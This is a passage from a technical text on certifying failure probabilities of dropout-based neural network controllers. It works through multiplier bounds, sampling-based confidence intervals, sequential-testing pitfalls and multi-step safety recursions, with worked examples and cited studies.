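A controller usually needs a bound on the probability of failure. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) start from this requirement in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, where they ask that a linear constraint on the output hold with high probability for every input. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) likewise seeks error bounds that hold with a stated probability. The functional Lagrangian can also give such a bound with the 0-or-1 function introduced earlier. The function's jump causes no difficulty when the output is a single number.

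For the four-unit controller on $[0,1]$, the next state $y=(1.5-S)x$ always lies in $[0,1.5]$ and can only leave the safe set at the top. Treating the controller and plant as one random layer gives

$$\Pr(y>1)\;\le\;\max_{0\le y\le1.5}\big(\mathbf 1[y>1]-\lambda(y)\big)+\max_{0\le x\le1}\mathbb E\big[\lambda((1.5-S)x)\big].$$

If $\lambda(y)$ is never below the cost, the first maximum is at most zero and the second is a valid bound by itself. Several familiar inequalities come out of this formula, depending on the multiplier:

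| Multiplier $\lambda(y)$ | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| $y$ (Markov) | 0.34 |
| $\big((y-0.194)/0.806\big)^2$ (Cantelli) | 0.181 |
| $e^{5.15(y-1)}$ | 0.179 |
| $10\max(0,\,y-0.9)$ | 0.096 |
| $\mathbf 1[y>1]$ (ideal) | 0.0208 |

In every row the worst state is $x=1$, where the mean next state is 0.34. No other linear multiplier improves on Markov's inequality here, so linear multipliers, which the dropout experiments used, could not certify a failure probability below 0.34 for this controller.

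Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance. For a quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the probability of exceeding $\mu+t$ is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Each unit contributes $a_i^2\,q(1-q)$ to the variance of the push, where $a_i$ is its push at $x=1$, so

$$\sigma^2=0.16\,(0.36+0.09+0.09+0.0625)=0.0964,$$

and with $t=1-0.34=0.66$ the bound is $0.0964/(0.0964+0.4356)\approx0.181$. No method that knows only the mean and variance can do better. A next state of just over 1 with probability 0.181, and about 0.194 otherwise, would have nearly the same mean and variance.

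A verifier may have only approximate values for the mean and variance. In *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) approximate a random network's output distribution by a mixture of normal distributions and bound the Wasserstein distance between the two. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and the errors in the mean and standard deviation are each at most that large. If the distance were 0.05 and the approximation had the correct mean and variance for the running example, a verifier would have to allow for a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.36, which would raise Cantelli's bound to about 0.26. The method covers Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by normal noise instead of switching them off, and they say it extends to other weight distributions.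 It works only at a finite set of inputs, so a region of states would need a further argument.

The fourth multiplier in the table gives no weight to next states below 0.9, so it is closely related to an average over the worst outcomes. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) bounds such an average, called the conditional value at risk, by sampling weights. For the four-unit controller at $x=1$, the average next state over the worst tenth of draws is 0.996. If a tenth or more of the draws left the safe set, that average would be above 1, so the failure probability is below 0.1. The average over the worst draws is therefore more useful than the overall mean, but a bound obtained by sampling is statistical rather than certified.

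Bounding the whole output distribution would give the failure probability directly. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for random inputs, with bounds that converge to the true distribution. Its method takes continuous inputs over a box, so it does not apply directly to dropout masks, whose entries take only two values.

The shape of the multiplier matters much more in a wide layer. In the 256-unit version of the controller, where the units share the same total push equally, Markov's inequality still gives a bound of 0.34 because the mean has not changed. Cantelli's inequality gives 0.003, and Hoeffding's, whose proof uses an exponential multiplier, gives $10^{-46}$. Berrada and colleagues saw a similar effect in a deterministic image classifier with random noise on its input. Linear multipliers raised its guaranteed AUC only from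 5.4% to 5.6%, while adding an exponential term raised it to 23.2%.

They also give formulas for using quadratic and exponential multipliers with dropout, but the formulas assume that each weight is dropped independently. Ordinary dropout drops all the weights leaving a unit together. Suppose a unit with output 1 and keep probability 0.8 feeds two neurons with equal weights of 1, and a later neuron takes the difference between the two signals. The difference is always zero if the weights are dropped together, but it has a variance of 0.5 if they are dropped independently. The formulas are therefore unsafe to use for a layer with several outputs, although this does not affect the dropout results above, which used linear multipliers.

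Berrada and colleagues' approach requires distributions with bounded support, meaning that every activation must always stay within finite limits. This is one of two limitations they name. Gaussian weights violate the requirement unless their tails are truncated, but dropout masks satisfy it when the inputs are bounded, because there are only finitely many masks.

The other limitation, the dependence on the boxes, applies fully to dropout. For the four-unit controller on $[0,1]$, plain intervals for free units put the next state in $[-1.45,1.5]$ instead of $[0,1.5]$. Markov's inequality needs a quantity that cannot be negative, so the verifier has to shift the next state up by 1.45 first. The bound becomes

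$$\frac{0.34+1.45}{1+1.45}\approx0.73,$$

more than twice as large, although neither the controller nor the mean has changed.

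## Estimating the probability from sampled masks

Linear multipliers could not certify a failure probability below 0.34 for the four-unit controller, although the true value at $x=1$ is 0.0208. Sampling a few hundred random masks usually gives a much tighter bound, and the number of masks needed does not depend on how many units the controller has. But the bound is statistical, so an unlucky sample can make it wrong.

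The procedure is:

1. Write down the claim, including the states, the mask law and the event that counts as a failure.
2. Choose the error $\theta$ to allow in the estimate, the probability $\gamma$ of exceeding it, and from these the number of masks $n$.
3. Draw $n$ masks independently from the mask law of the deployed controller.
4. Test each mask and count the failures, $k$.
5. Report a bound on the failure probability together with $n$, $k$ and $\gamma$.

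A typical result is "failure probability at most 0.031, with 95% confidence". The 0.031 is a bound on the probability of failure over the masks the controller will draw in use. The 95% confidence describes how reliably the procedure gives a true bound when the engineer's sample is random. If many engineers repeated the whole procedure, at least 95% of them would report a true bound.

As with checking every mask, the test in step 4 runs the subnetwork once for a single state and calls the verifier once for a region. The single-state result does not extend to neighbouring states. For a region, the share of masks that pass estimates $P_{\text{all}}$. A forward pass through a small network takes microseconds, while a verifier call can take a second or more, so each extra mask adds much more time for a region.

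### How many masks to draw

If $p$ is the true failure probability and $\hat p=k/n$ is the estimate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|>\theta\big)\le 2e^{-2n\theta^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}$$

masks are enough. For $\theta=\gamma=0.05$ this is 738 masks, and for $\theta=\gamma=0.075$ it is 292. Halving the error takes four times as many masks, but greater confidence costs little: reducing $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.005 only raises 738 to 1,199. (Listing all sixteen masks of the four-unit controller is obviously quicker. It is useful here because the right answer is known.)

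Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, $p=0.5$, so it is wasteful for a controller that rarely fails. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities instead. Its upper end $u$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\gamma/2$, and its lower end $\ell$ is the one at which $k$ or more would:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj u^j(1-u)^{n-j}=\frac{\gamma}{2},\qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom nj \ell^{\,j}(1-\ell)^{n-j}=\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

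($\ell$ is 0 if $k=0$, and $u$ is 1 if $k=n$.) Suppose 15 of 738 masks fail at $x=1$, which is about the expected number. Hoeffding's inequality puts the failure probability between 0 and 0.070, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.011 to 0.033. A safety claim needs only the upper bound, so we can assign all of $\gamma$ to it, which lowers it to the 0.031 quoted above.

The textbook interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is not safe here. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists it among methods whose error rates exceed their stated levels, and reports that many simulation tools use such methods. The interval is unreliable when failures are rare, because a sample with no failures gives a zero-width interval at zero. For the four-unit controller and 100 masks, the nominal 95% interval contains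 the true value only about 88% of the time.

### Using a rough estimate to save samples

Massart's inequality is tighter than Hoeffding's when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, but the sample size it gives depends on $p$, which is unknown. Cyrille Jegourel and colleagues dealt with this by using a confidence interval $[a,b]$ for $p$ that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha<\gamma$. If $b<0.5$, it is enough that

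$$n>\frac{2}{9\theta^2}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha}\Big)\,(3b+\theta)\big(3(1-b)-\theta\big).$$

Suppose we want to estimate the four-unit controller's failure probability to within 0.01, with $\gamma=0.05$. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 masks. With $\alpha=0.01$, a first sample of 738 masks with 15 failures gives $b=0.038$, and the formula then requires 3,101 fresh masks. The total is 3,839 masks, almost 80% fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

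In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used this inequality with $\theta=\gamma=0.075$ and $\alpha=0.05$. Hoeffding's formula, which they call the Chernoff bound, requires 292 sampled networks. Massart's requires at most 171 when $b\le0.1$ and at most 181 when $a\ge0.9$. For probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.79, Massart's formula doesn't reduce the number of samples, so their program uses whichever number is smaller.

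Their guarantee has a gap, however, because the program recomputes the interval after every sample, each time with the full $\alpha$, and stops when it has enough samples. A guarantee for one interval does not cover a series of them. Budde and colleagues call the method of Jegourel and colleagues sound, but they describe it as a two-step procedure, like the calculation above. The inequalities are loose enough that the actual error rate may still be below 7.5%, but the argument does not prove it.

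### Dropout networks that looked almost deterministic

Cardelli and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that a randomly drawn network has an adversarial example, an input close to a given one that changes the output too much. They drew networks from three Bayesian models and checked each network separately. One model used Monte Carlo dropout, so each of its networks was an ordinary subnetwork. The other two used variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method that doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution.

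In the main test, networks with 512 hidden units distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. The drop rate was 0.5. For each sampled network, a verifier computed how far the output could move while the pixels in one part of the image varied within a box. Varying the whole image would have been too slow. As the box grew, the dropout model's estimated robustness fell abruptly from 1 to 0, while that of the other two models fell gradually. Nearly all the dropout subnetworks therefore passed or failed together. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate the uncertainty about the weights.

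This is encouraging for sampling, because probabilities near 0 and 1 need the fewest samples to estimate. But "almost deterministic" here means to within an error of 0.075. A failure probability of 0.0208 would look like 0 with an error that large, so the four-unit controller might have looked deterministic too.

A second set of tests used all ten digits and two kinds of road sign, and replaced the verifier with standard attacks. The dropout results again clustered near 0 and 1, and each image took about two minutes. These results are weaker evidence of safety, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

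### Rare failures

With 100 sampled masks, the probability of observing no failures of the four-unit controller at $x=1$ is $0.9792^{100}\approx0.12$. An engineer who observes none can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.030, but not that it is zero. The bound is correct here, since the actual failure probability is 0.0208.

Estimating a probability to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.84 million masks by Hoeffding's inequality, or about three weeks at one second per verifier call. If no sampled mask fails, 2,995 masks are enough to bound the failure probability by 0.001 at the same confidence, since $0.999^{2995}\approx0.05$. In general, $n$ masks without a failure give a bound of about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million masks.

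However, the controller is likely to pass this test only if its true failure probability is well below the bound. If that probability is 0.0005, the controller meets the target of 0.001, but all 2,995 sampled masks will pass only 22% of the time. If it is 0.0001, they will all pass 74% of the time.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, save samples by testing only whether a probability is below a limit. Their tool, PROVERO, starts by testing values far from the limit, which needs few samples, and moves closer only if those tests are inconclusive. For a limit of 0.1, a precision of 0.001 and 99% confidence, they calculate that plain estimation takes over 55 million samples, while PROVERO takes 4,246 if the true probability is 0.3. This comparison slightly favors PROVERO, because Hoeffding's inequality would reduce the 55 million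 to 10.6 million, and 0.3 is far from 0.1. The tool also works on randomized networks, as long as no run affects a later one.

PROVERO's "no" answers depend on an inequality that does not hold when the deviation is much larger than the mean. Baluta and colleagues set both the limit and the precision to 0.001 in their experiments and allowed an error rate of 1%. With those settings, the algorithm as printed begins by drawing 17 samples and answers "no" if even one fails. If the true probability is exactly 0.001, this first step wrongly answers "no" 1.7% of the time, which exceeds the allowed 1%. The "yes" answers use a different, valid inequality, so certificates that the failure probability is low are unaffected.

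### Sampling only the undecided groups

Mask groups can reduce the cost of a small error much further. Suppose a verifier has proven masks of total mass $s$ safe and has left masks of mass $U$ undecided. If a share $r$ of the undecided mass is safe, the safety probability is $s+Ur$. Only $r$ needs sampling, and an error of $\theta/U$ in $r$ changes the final answer by only $\theta$. The number of masks is therefore

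$$n\ge\frac{U^2\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}.$$

After splitting on three units, the four-unit controller has $s=0.928$ and $U=0.064$. Estimating the probability to within 0.001 at 95% confidence now takes 7,555 masks instead of 1.84 million. To draw each mask, a program picks an undecided group with probability proportional to its mass (here 010· or 001·, equally often), then randomly keeps or drops each free unit according to its dropout probability. About a fifth of these masks fail. If 1,511 did, the estimate would be $0.928+0.064\times0.8=0.9792$.

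Sampling also helps with groups that remain undecided because of a few unusual masks, like the earlier group that drops 51 of 256 units. If 2,995 random choices of the 51 units produce no failure, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the group is unsafe. With several such groups, the error probability $\gamma$ must be divided among them. The combined bound is statistical, even though proofs cover most of the probability mass.

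### Stopping when the result looks good

All the sample sizes above assume that $n$ does not depend on the results. In practice, engineers watch the results come in and are tempted to stop when they look good. Suppose an engineer tests the false claim that the four-unit controller fails with probability at most 0.02. A run of 149 masks without a failure would support the claim at 95% confidence, and this happens 4.4% of the time. If the engineer starts again with a new seed whenever a mask fails, and allows ten attempts, they will certify the false claim 36% of the time.

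Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that most earlier work in their field made a version of this mistake. The methods gathered samples, computed an interval, and gathered more if it was too wide, using the full error probability each time. They also prove that for the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's, and for some values of $p$, repeating this check forever is certain to produce an interval that excludes $p$ at some point. Signs of this mistake in a report are an unusual sample size that appears in no plan, a bound just inside the limit, and no record of abandoned runs.

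The simplest remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide $\gamma$ among them. With ten checks and a total $\gamma$ of 5%, reaching an error of 0.05 takes 1,199 masks instead of 738.

A confidence sequence allows a check after every mask. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the difference from an ordinary interval is that "for every $n$" goes inside the probability:

$$\Pr\big(\text{for every }n,\ |\hat p_n-p|\le b_n\big)\ge1-\gamma .$$

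*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that allots an error probability of $\gamma_n=6\gamma/(\pi^2n^2)$ to the $n$th check, so that the total over all $n$ is $\gamma$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives $b_n=\sqrt{\ln(2/\gamma_n)/(2n)}$. With this construction, being able to stop at any time requires many more masks, about 4,170 for an error of 0.05.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a narrower bound, $\sqrt{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\gamma)/(2n)}$, but it is not valid for every $p$. Each doubling of $n$ uses up a share of the error probability, and these shares are proportional to $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, whose sum diverges. If $p=0.5$, the estimate is certain to fall outside the bound eventually, though this could take an enormous number of samples.

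The most efficient methods in Kueffner and colleagues' comparison work like betting. For each candidate value of the failure probability $p$, a gambler starts with 1 and bets on the outcomes at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the probability that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The analyst can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any value for which the fortune has reached 20 at any time. In one version, the gambler initially treats all values of $p$ as equally likely and updates after each result. With this version, the analyst needs about 12,400 masks without a failure to bound $p$ by 0.001, compared with 2,995 for a sample size fixed in advance.

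Kueffner and colleagues' implementation needed 50 times fewer samples on average, across a set of standard models, than the only earlier sound method they knew of. Part of that gain comes from choosing where to sample in models with many states, so the gain would be smaller for a plain list of masks.

### Other mistakes and how they show

Drawing masks from the wrong distribution can greatly change the estimated probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how often a controller with memory makes a bad choice, given the memory states that can occur. For navigation on a 4×4 grid, a slow, more exhaustive method gave 1.44%. Sampling memory states uniformly gave 23.87%, because most of them never occur, while sampling with a learned filter gave 1.42%. Drawing the four-unit controller's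 masks uniformly would cause a similar error, but masks need no learned filter because their distribution is known. A quick check is to compare how often each unit is kept in the sample with the stated keep probability.

Another mistake is to choose the state after seeing the samples. If an engineer tests 100 states with a 95% interval for each, about five of the intervals may be wrong, and the most favorable one is more likely than most to be one of them. Its estimate tends to get worse when someone draws fresh masks at that state. To cover all 100 states at once, the engineer can use $\gamma/100$ for each, which raises the number of masks from 738 to 1,659. The same masks can be used for every state, because adding up error probabilities does not require independence. This works for a finite list of states, but a region still needs a verifier.

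When the claim is about a region, the mask must stay fixed until the verifier finishes. Otherwise, a verifier that splits the region into boxes may check each box on a different subnetwork. In the earlier example with states $a$ and $b$, drawing a new mask for each state would make both checks pass a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0.25 although $P_{\text{all}}=0$. Different results from the verifier on the same saved mask reveal this error, and writing the mask into the weights before the verifier starts prevents it.

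Verifiers can also return "unknown", which does not count as safe. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested how small errors in the weights of one layer affect a digit classifier. With errors of up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, their verifier proved 69 of 100 images safe and an older method proved 13. Both methods returned "unknown" for the remaining images because their bounds were too loose. The network was the same in both tests, so the difference of 56 images is due to the verification methods.

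A report should therefore count safe masks, unsafe masks and timeouts separately. Suppose that out of 738 masks, a verifier proves 700 safe, finds counterexamples for 15 and times out on 23. Treating the 23 as unsafe gives a lower bound of 0.930 on the safety probability, and treating them as safe gives an upper bound of 0.989. Both bounds hold together with 95% confidence. If the verifier had a time limit but the reported safe and unsafe counts add up to the whole sample, readers should check whether any masks timed out and how they were counted.

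NNV3 also has a sampling mode for networks that are too large for its exact methods. It runs the network on sampled inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee about the outputs. This guarantee is useful when the inputs are random, but it does not prove a claim about every state in a region. Applying it to a dropout controller would still require masks sampled from the controller's own dropout distribution.

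Reused seeds make a sample look larger than it is. If ten computers each test 100 masks from the same seed, the log has 1,000 entries but only 100 independent draws. If none fails, the apparent bound for the four-unit controller is 0.003, about a seventh of the true failure probability. The probability of seeing no failures is still 12%, as before, whereas with 1,000 independent masks it would be below one in a billion. In a layer of 256 units with $q=0.8$, two identical masks almost certainly mean that a seed was reused, because each mask is so improbable. With four units, identical masks are normal, so the sign of a reused seed is a repeated sequence of masks.

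## From one decision to a whole run of the controlled system

All the bounds so far concern a single decision. Over a run of $T$ steps, a controller that redraws its mask each time uses one of $(2^n)^T$ sequences of masks. The four-unit controller has 256 sequences for two steps and about a trillion for ten. Listing them all soon becomes impractical, so a verifier has to combine results about single steps.

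### Multiplying one-step bounds

Suppose a verifier has proven that, from every state in the safe set $X$, the next state is in $X$ with probability at least $p$. Then a run that starts in $X$ stays there for $T$ steps with probability at least $p^T$. Each step uses a fresh mask, independent of everything before it, so the next step is safe with probability at least $p$ from whichever state in $X$ the run has reached. These per-step bounds multiply to give $p^T$.

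With $p=0.9792$, the bound for the four-unit controller is 0.9588 for two steps, 0.810 for ten and 0.122 for a hundred.

The one-step bound has to hold on the whole safe set, not just at the starting state. At $x=2/3$, no mask can move the state out of the safe set in one step, so the one-step safety probability there is 1. But if the first mask drops every unit, the next state is 1, where the controller fails with probability 0.0208. Multiplying the starting state's probability by itself for each step would therefore wrongly give a safety probability of 1 for the whole run.

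A statistical bound can also go into the product, and its error probability does not grow with $T$, because the same statement about $X$ serves every step. For example, the earlier sample with 15 failures among 738 masks gave a failure probability of at most 0.031, with 95% confidence. The two-step safety probability is then at least $0.969^2\approx0.939$, with the same confidence. (That sample tested only $x=1$, but this is the worst state for every mask.)

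The product is pessimistic because it counts only runs in which every mask is safe on all of $X$. In a run of 100 steps, the four-unit controller draws at least one of its four failing masks 88% of the time. This usually does no harm, because the state is already close to zero and even the worst mask multiplies it by only 1.5.

### A backward recursion over state cells

To take the position of the state into account, a verifier can cut the safe set into cells and work backwards from the end of the run. Let $V_k(c)$ be a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for $k$ more steps from any state in cell $c$. With no steps left, $V_0(c)=1$ for every cell in the safe set. Everything outside the safe set always has the value 0. The remaining values come from

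$$V_k(c)=\sum_{G}\Pr(G)\,\min_{c'\in R(c,G)}V_{k-1}(c'),$$

where the sum runs over mask groups and $R(c,G)$ contains every cell that some state in $c$ can reach under some mask in $G$. In words, the verifier multiplies each group's mass by the worst value among the cells it can reach, and adds the results.

The bound is valid because any mask in $G$ takes any state in $c$ to some cell in $R(c,G)$, and that cell's value is at least the minimum. Bounds on the next state can only make $R(c,G)$ too large, which can only lower the result. The sets $R(c,G)$ don't depend on $k$, so the verifier computes them once, and each further step needs only multiplication and addition. The work grows in proportion to $T$ instead of exponentially.

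For the four-unit controller, take the cells $A=[0,2/3]$ and $B=(2/3,1]$. With one step left, $V_1(A)=1$ and $V_1(B)=0.9792$. With two steps left, there are three groups of masks to consider from cell $B$:

| Push $S$ | Mass | Worst cell reached from $B$ | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.8960 | $A$ | 1 | 0.8960 |
| 0.55 or 0.60 | 0.0832 | $B$ | 0.9792 | 0.0815 |
| 0.30 or less | 0.0208 | outside | 0 | 0 |

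The sum is 0.9775, while the product is 0.9588. The sum is also the exact probability from $x=1$, because from there the two lower groups actually land in $B$ or outside, and every state they can reach in $B$ fails under the same four masks.

Over longer runs the recursion stays well ahead of the product, but it also becomes loose:

| Steps from $x=1$ | Product | Recursion, two cells |
|---|---|---|
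| 1 | 0.9792 | 0.9792 |
| 2 | 0.9588 | 0.9775 |
| 3 | 0.9389 | 0.9769 |
| 10 | 0.8104 | 0.9738 |
| 100 | 0.1222 | 0.9341 |

The bound is loose because the calculation treats every state in $A$ like the worst one. It treats a state of 0.01 as 2/3, for example, so in the calculation two unlucky masks in a row are always enough to leave the safe set. Splitting $A$ at 4/9 adds a third cell, from which leaving takes three unlucky masks in a row, and this change alone raises the hundred-step bound to 0.976.

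A well-chosen function of the state can replace the cells and bound the risk for every horizon at once. For this controller, the average of $(x')^{14}$ over the masks is about $0.81\,x^{14}$. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, a fact that the betting method for confidence sequences also uses. So the probability that a run starting at $x$ ever leaves the safe set is at most $x^{14}$, which is 0.0024 for $x=0.65$. Applying this bound to the states that the controller can reach from $x=1$ gives a safety probability of at least 0.9769 for a run of any length. The exact probability for three steps is 0.9773, so nearly all the risk comes in the first two or three steps, before the state has shrunk.

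Such a function is harder to find for a real controller and may not exist. If noise kept pushing the state back towards 1, every step would carry a new risk and the safety probability would fall towards zero.

### Holding one mask for the whole run

A controller that keeps one mask throughout has only $2^n$ possible behaviours, however long the run. From $x=1$, the twelve safe masks of the four-unit controller keep the state in $[0,1]$ forever, and the other four fail at the first step. The safety probability is therefore 0.9792 at every horizon, slightly higher than with redrawn masks.

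From $x=0.5$ the order reverses. The mask that drops every unit pushes the state out in two steps, first to 0.75 and then to 1.125, while the three masks that keep only one of the smaller units take four steps.

| Steps from $x=0.5$ | Held mask | Redrawn masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9984 | 0.999997 |
| 3 | 0.9984 | above 0.9999 |
| 4 or more | 0.9792 | above 0.9999 |

A held mask with a multiplier above 1 eventually pushes the state out from any positive start. A controller that draws a fresh mask at each step would need several bad draws close together to do the same. A test that runs for only three steps would miss most of the held-mask controller's failures.

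The product and the recursion both assume a fresh mask at each step, so they are not generally valid for held masks. In the earlier example of a hundred equally likely masks, each unsafe at a different state, suppose that from a safe starting state each mask moves the plant to the state where that mask is unsafe. With fresh masks, the two-step safety probability is 0.99, but a held mask always fails at the second step. $P_{\text{all}}$ remains valid for held masks and is zero here. When $P_{\text{all}}$ is too conservative, a verifier can follow each mask or mask group through all $T$ steps and add up the probabilities of those that stay safe.

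### Leaving out the unsafe masks

An engineer can forbid the four failing masks instead of bounding their effect. The controller checks each mask it draws against a list of the forbidden ones and draws again if it finds a match, which takes 1.02 draws on average. Each of the twelve remaining masks maps $[0,1]$ into itself, so a state that starts in this interval stays there, whether the controller keeps one mask for the whole run, draws a new one at each step or always picks the worst allowed mask.

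But this is a different controller. The coins are no longer independent, because if the first unit drops out, at least two of the others must stay. The mean push rises from 1.16 to 1.179, so the mean action at $x=1$ changes from $-1.16$ to $-1.179$. Scaling by $1/0.8$ therefore no longer makes the average match the network with dropout off. The standard deviation of the push falls from 0.310 to 0.284, so an alarm that uses the spread of the outputs would need a new threshold.

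In a large network, the engineer would have to allow only the groups of masks that a verifier has proven safe, which also rejects safe masks in undecided groups. When the four-unit controller is split on three units, the proven groups have a total mass of 0.928, and the engineer would have to reject masks 0101 and 0011 although both are safe. A less restrictive rule rejects masks only when the state is above 2/3, because below that every mask is safe for the next step.

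The guarantee also depends on the plant model. If the state grew by a factor of 1.6 per step instead of 1.5, the two allowed masks with a push of 0.55 would take a state of 1 to 1.05. The controller would then fail at $x=1$ with probability 0.052, even though its certificate rules out failure.

### The same recursion for Bayesian networks

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, developed a recursion of this kind for a related problem, in which the random network is a learned model of the plant and the controller is deterministic. They bound the probability that the system reaches a goal region within $N$ steps without first entering an unsafe state. The calculation starts with the value 1 for cells in the goal and 0 for all others, and runs backwards. The model draws new weights at every step, as a controller with fresh masks does.

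For each cell, their algorithm samples weight boxes as in their 2020 method and propagates each box together with the cell and the actions the controller can take there. In the simplest version, it keeps a box if every reachable cell has at least a threshold value $v$. The new value of the cell is $v$ times the total probability of the kept boxes, times a factor for noise in the plant. In their experiments, that factor is $0.99^n$ for $n$ state variables, so with four variables the value falls by about 4% at each step even if the kept boxes have a total probability of 1.

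A single threshold discards information. For the four-unit controller over two steps, $v=1$ gives 0.896 and $v=0.9792$ gives 0.9588, which is no better than the product. The general formula allows several thresholds, and using both thresholds together gives 0.9775 again.

The test system was a puck with four state variables (two for position and two for velocity) that had to steer around obstacles. For controllers trained in the usual way, the certified probability averaged over all cells was between 0.19 and 0.21 on the three obstacle layouts, while about 80% of simulated runs succeeded. When the researchers used the recursion to choose the action with the highest bound in each cell, the averages rose to 0.79, 0.60 and 0.71, and between 94% and 100% of simulated runs succeeded. So the low bounds were due partly to the controllers and partly to the method.

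The calculation is slow, taking about six hours on 90 processor cores to certify 50 steps, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Deeper networks loosen the bounds. The average bound was 0.811 with one hidden layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but increased the running time by a factor of 1.5.

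Wicker and colleagues used variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, not dropout. For a dropout network, mask groups could again replace the weight boxes. Wicker and colleagues also describe work by Lechner and colleagues in which the random network is the controller, as it is here. That method needs a known, noise-free plant and a weight distribution with a single peak, whereas a dropout weight has two possible values.

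### Finite state spaces and model checking

If the plant has finitely many states and actions, no cells are necessary and existing software can do the whole calculation. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combine a random controller with a model of its environment. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

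$$\Pr(s\to s')=\sum_a \Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

In their example, the controller goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads from the first state to the second with probability 0.2, so going up contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving between those states. Their program starts from the initial state and adds only states that the controller can reach. The result is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on the current one. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability that, for example, a collision ever occurs.

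The difficulty of the analysis depends on the number of states but not on the size of the network, because the program only queries the network for action probabilities. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, the chain had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the analysis took 22 minutes.

One of their comparisons shows an error much like verifying a network with dropout off. An earlier method followed only the most likely action in each state. In a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, it gave a collision probability of 0, but an analysis that included every action the controller might take gave 1. There was no time limit, so even a small risk at each step can add up to certainty. In the grid world, though, both methods gave 0.84 for a collision within 100 steps.

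The controllers in these tests had no dropout and produced action probabilities directly, after training with an algorithm called PPO. The method would also fit a dropout controller with fresh masks, because $\pi(a\mid s)$ is then the total probability of the masks under which the network chooses $a$. Checking every mask gives this probability exactly, and checking groups of masks gives lower and upper bounds. Gross and Spieker require a controller without memory, which rules out a held mask because the mask is a kind of memory. A held mask can be handled by building one chain for each mask and averaging the results, which would take sixteen chains for the four-unit controller.

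### Simulating whole runs of a driving controller

A car that steers from camera images has far too many states for either approach. But a simulator can produce complete runs, each of which either passes or fails. The sample-size formulas for masks apply unchanged to runs of any length.

Michelmore and colleagues did this in the CARLA driving simulator. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the task of entering a roundabout from about 10 metres away and taking the first exit without crossing set boundaries. The training data came from the simulator's autopilot at noon in clear weather. The controllers received small greyscale images.

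At each step, the car executed the most likely steering interval rather than the output of one random network. Each sample was a whole simulator run, so the resulting percentages are not probabilities over masks.

Of the three controllers, only the dropout controller had a perfect score in the conditions it was trained on. Its estimated safety was 0.87 (no margin of error given) across other weather conditions without rain, and fell to 0.58 (±0.05) when rain was included. Across all weather conditions, variational inference scored 0.91 (±0.05) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.766 (±0.05). Most of the variational controller's failures involved veering into the centre lane of the roundabout.

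The figure of 0.58 depends heavily on how many runs were rainy. If the dropout controller failed in every rainy run, the fall from 0.87 to 0.58 means that about a third of the runs were rainy, and the share was larger if it sometimes succeeded in rain. The same controller would score higher in a city with less rain. A separate estimate for each kind of weather would be more useful, because anyone could then weight the estimates by the local climate.

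Michelmore and colleagues think retraining the dropout controller in all weather conditions would probably give a perfect score again, but they did not test this. The ranking of the three methods is also based on one roundabout and one trained network per method. The next section covers the separate question of whether the spread of a dropout network's outputs reflects its lack of training in rain.

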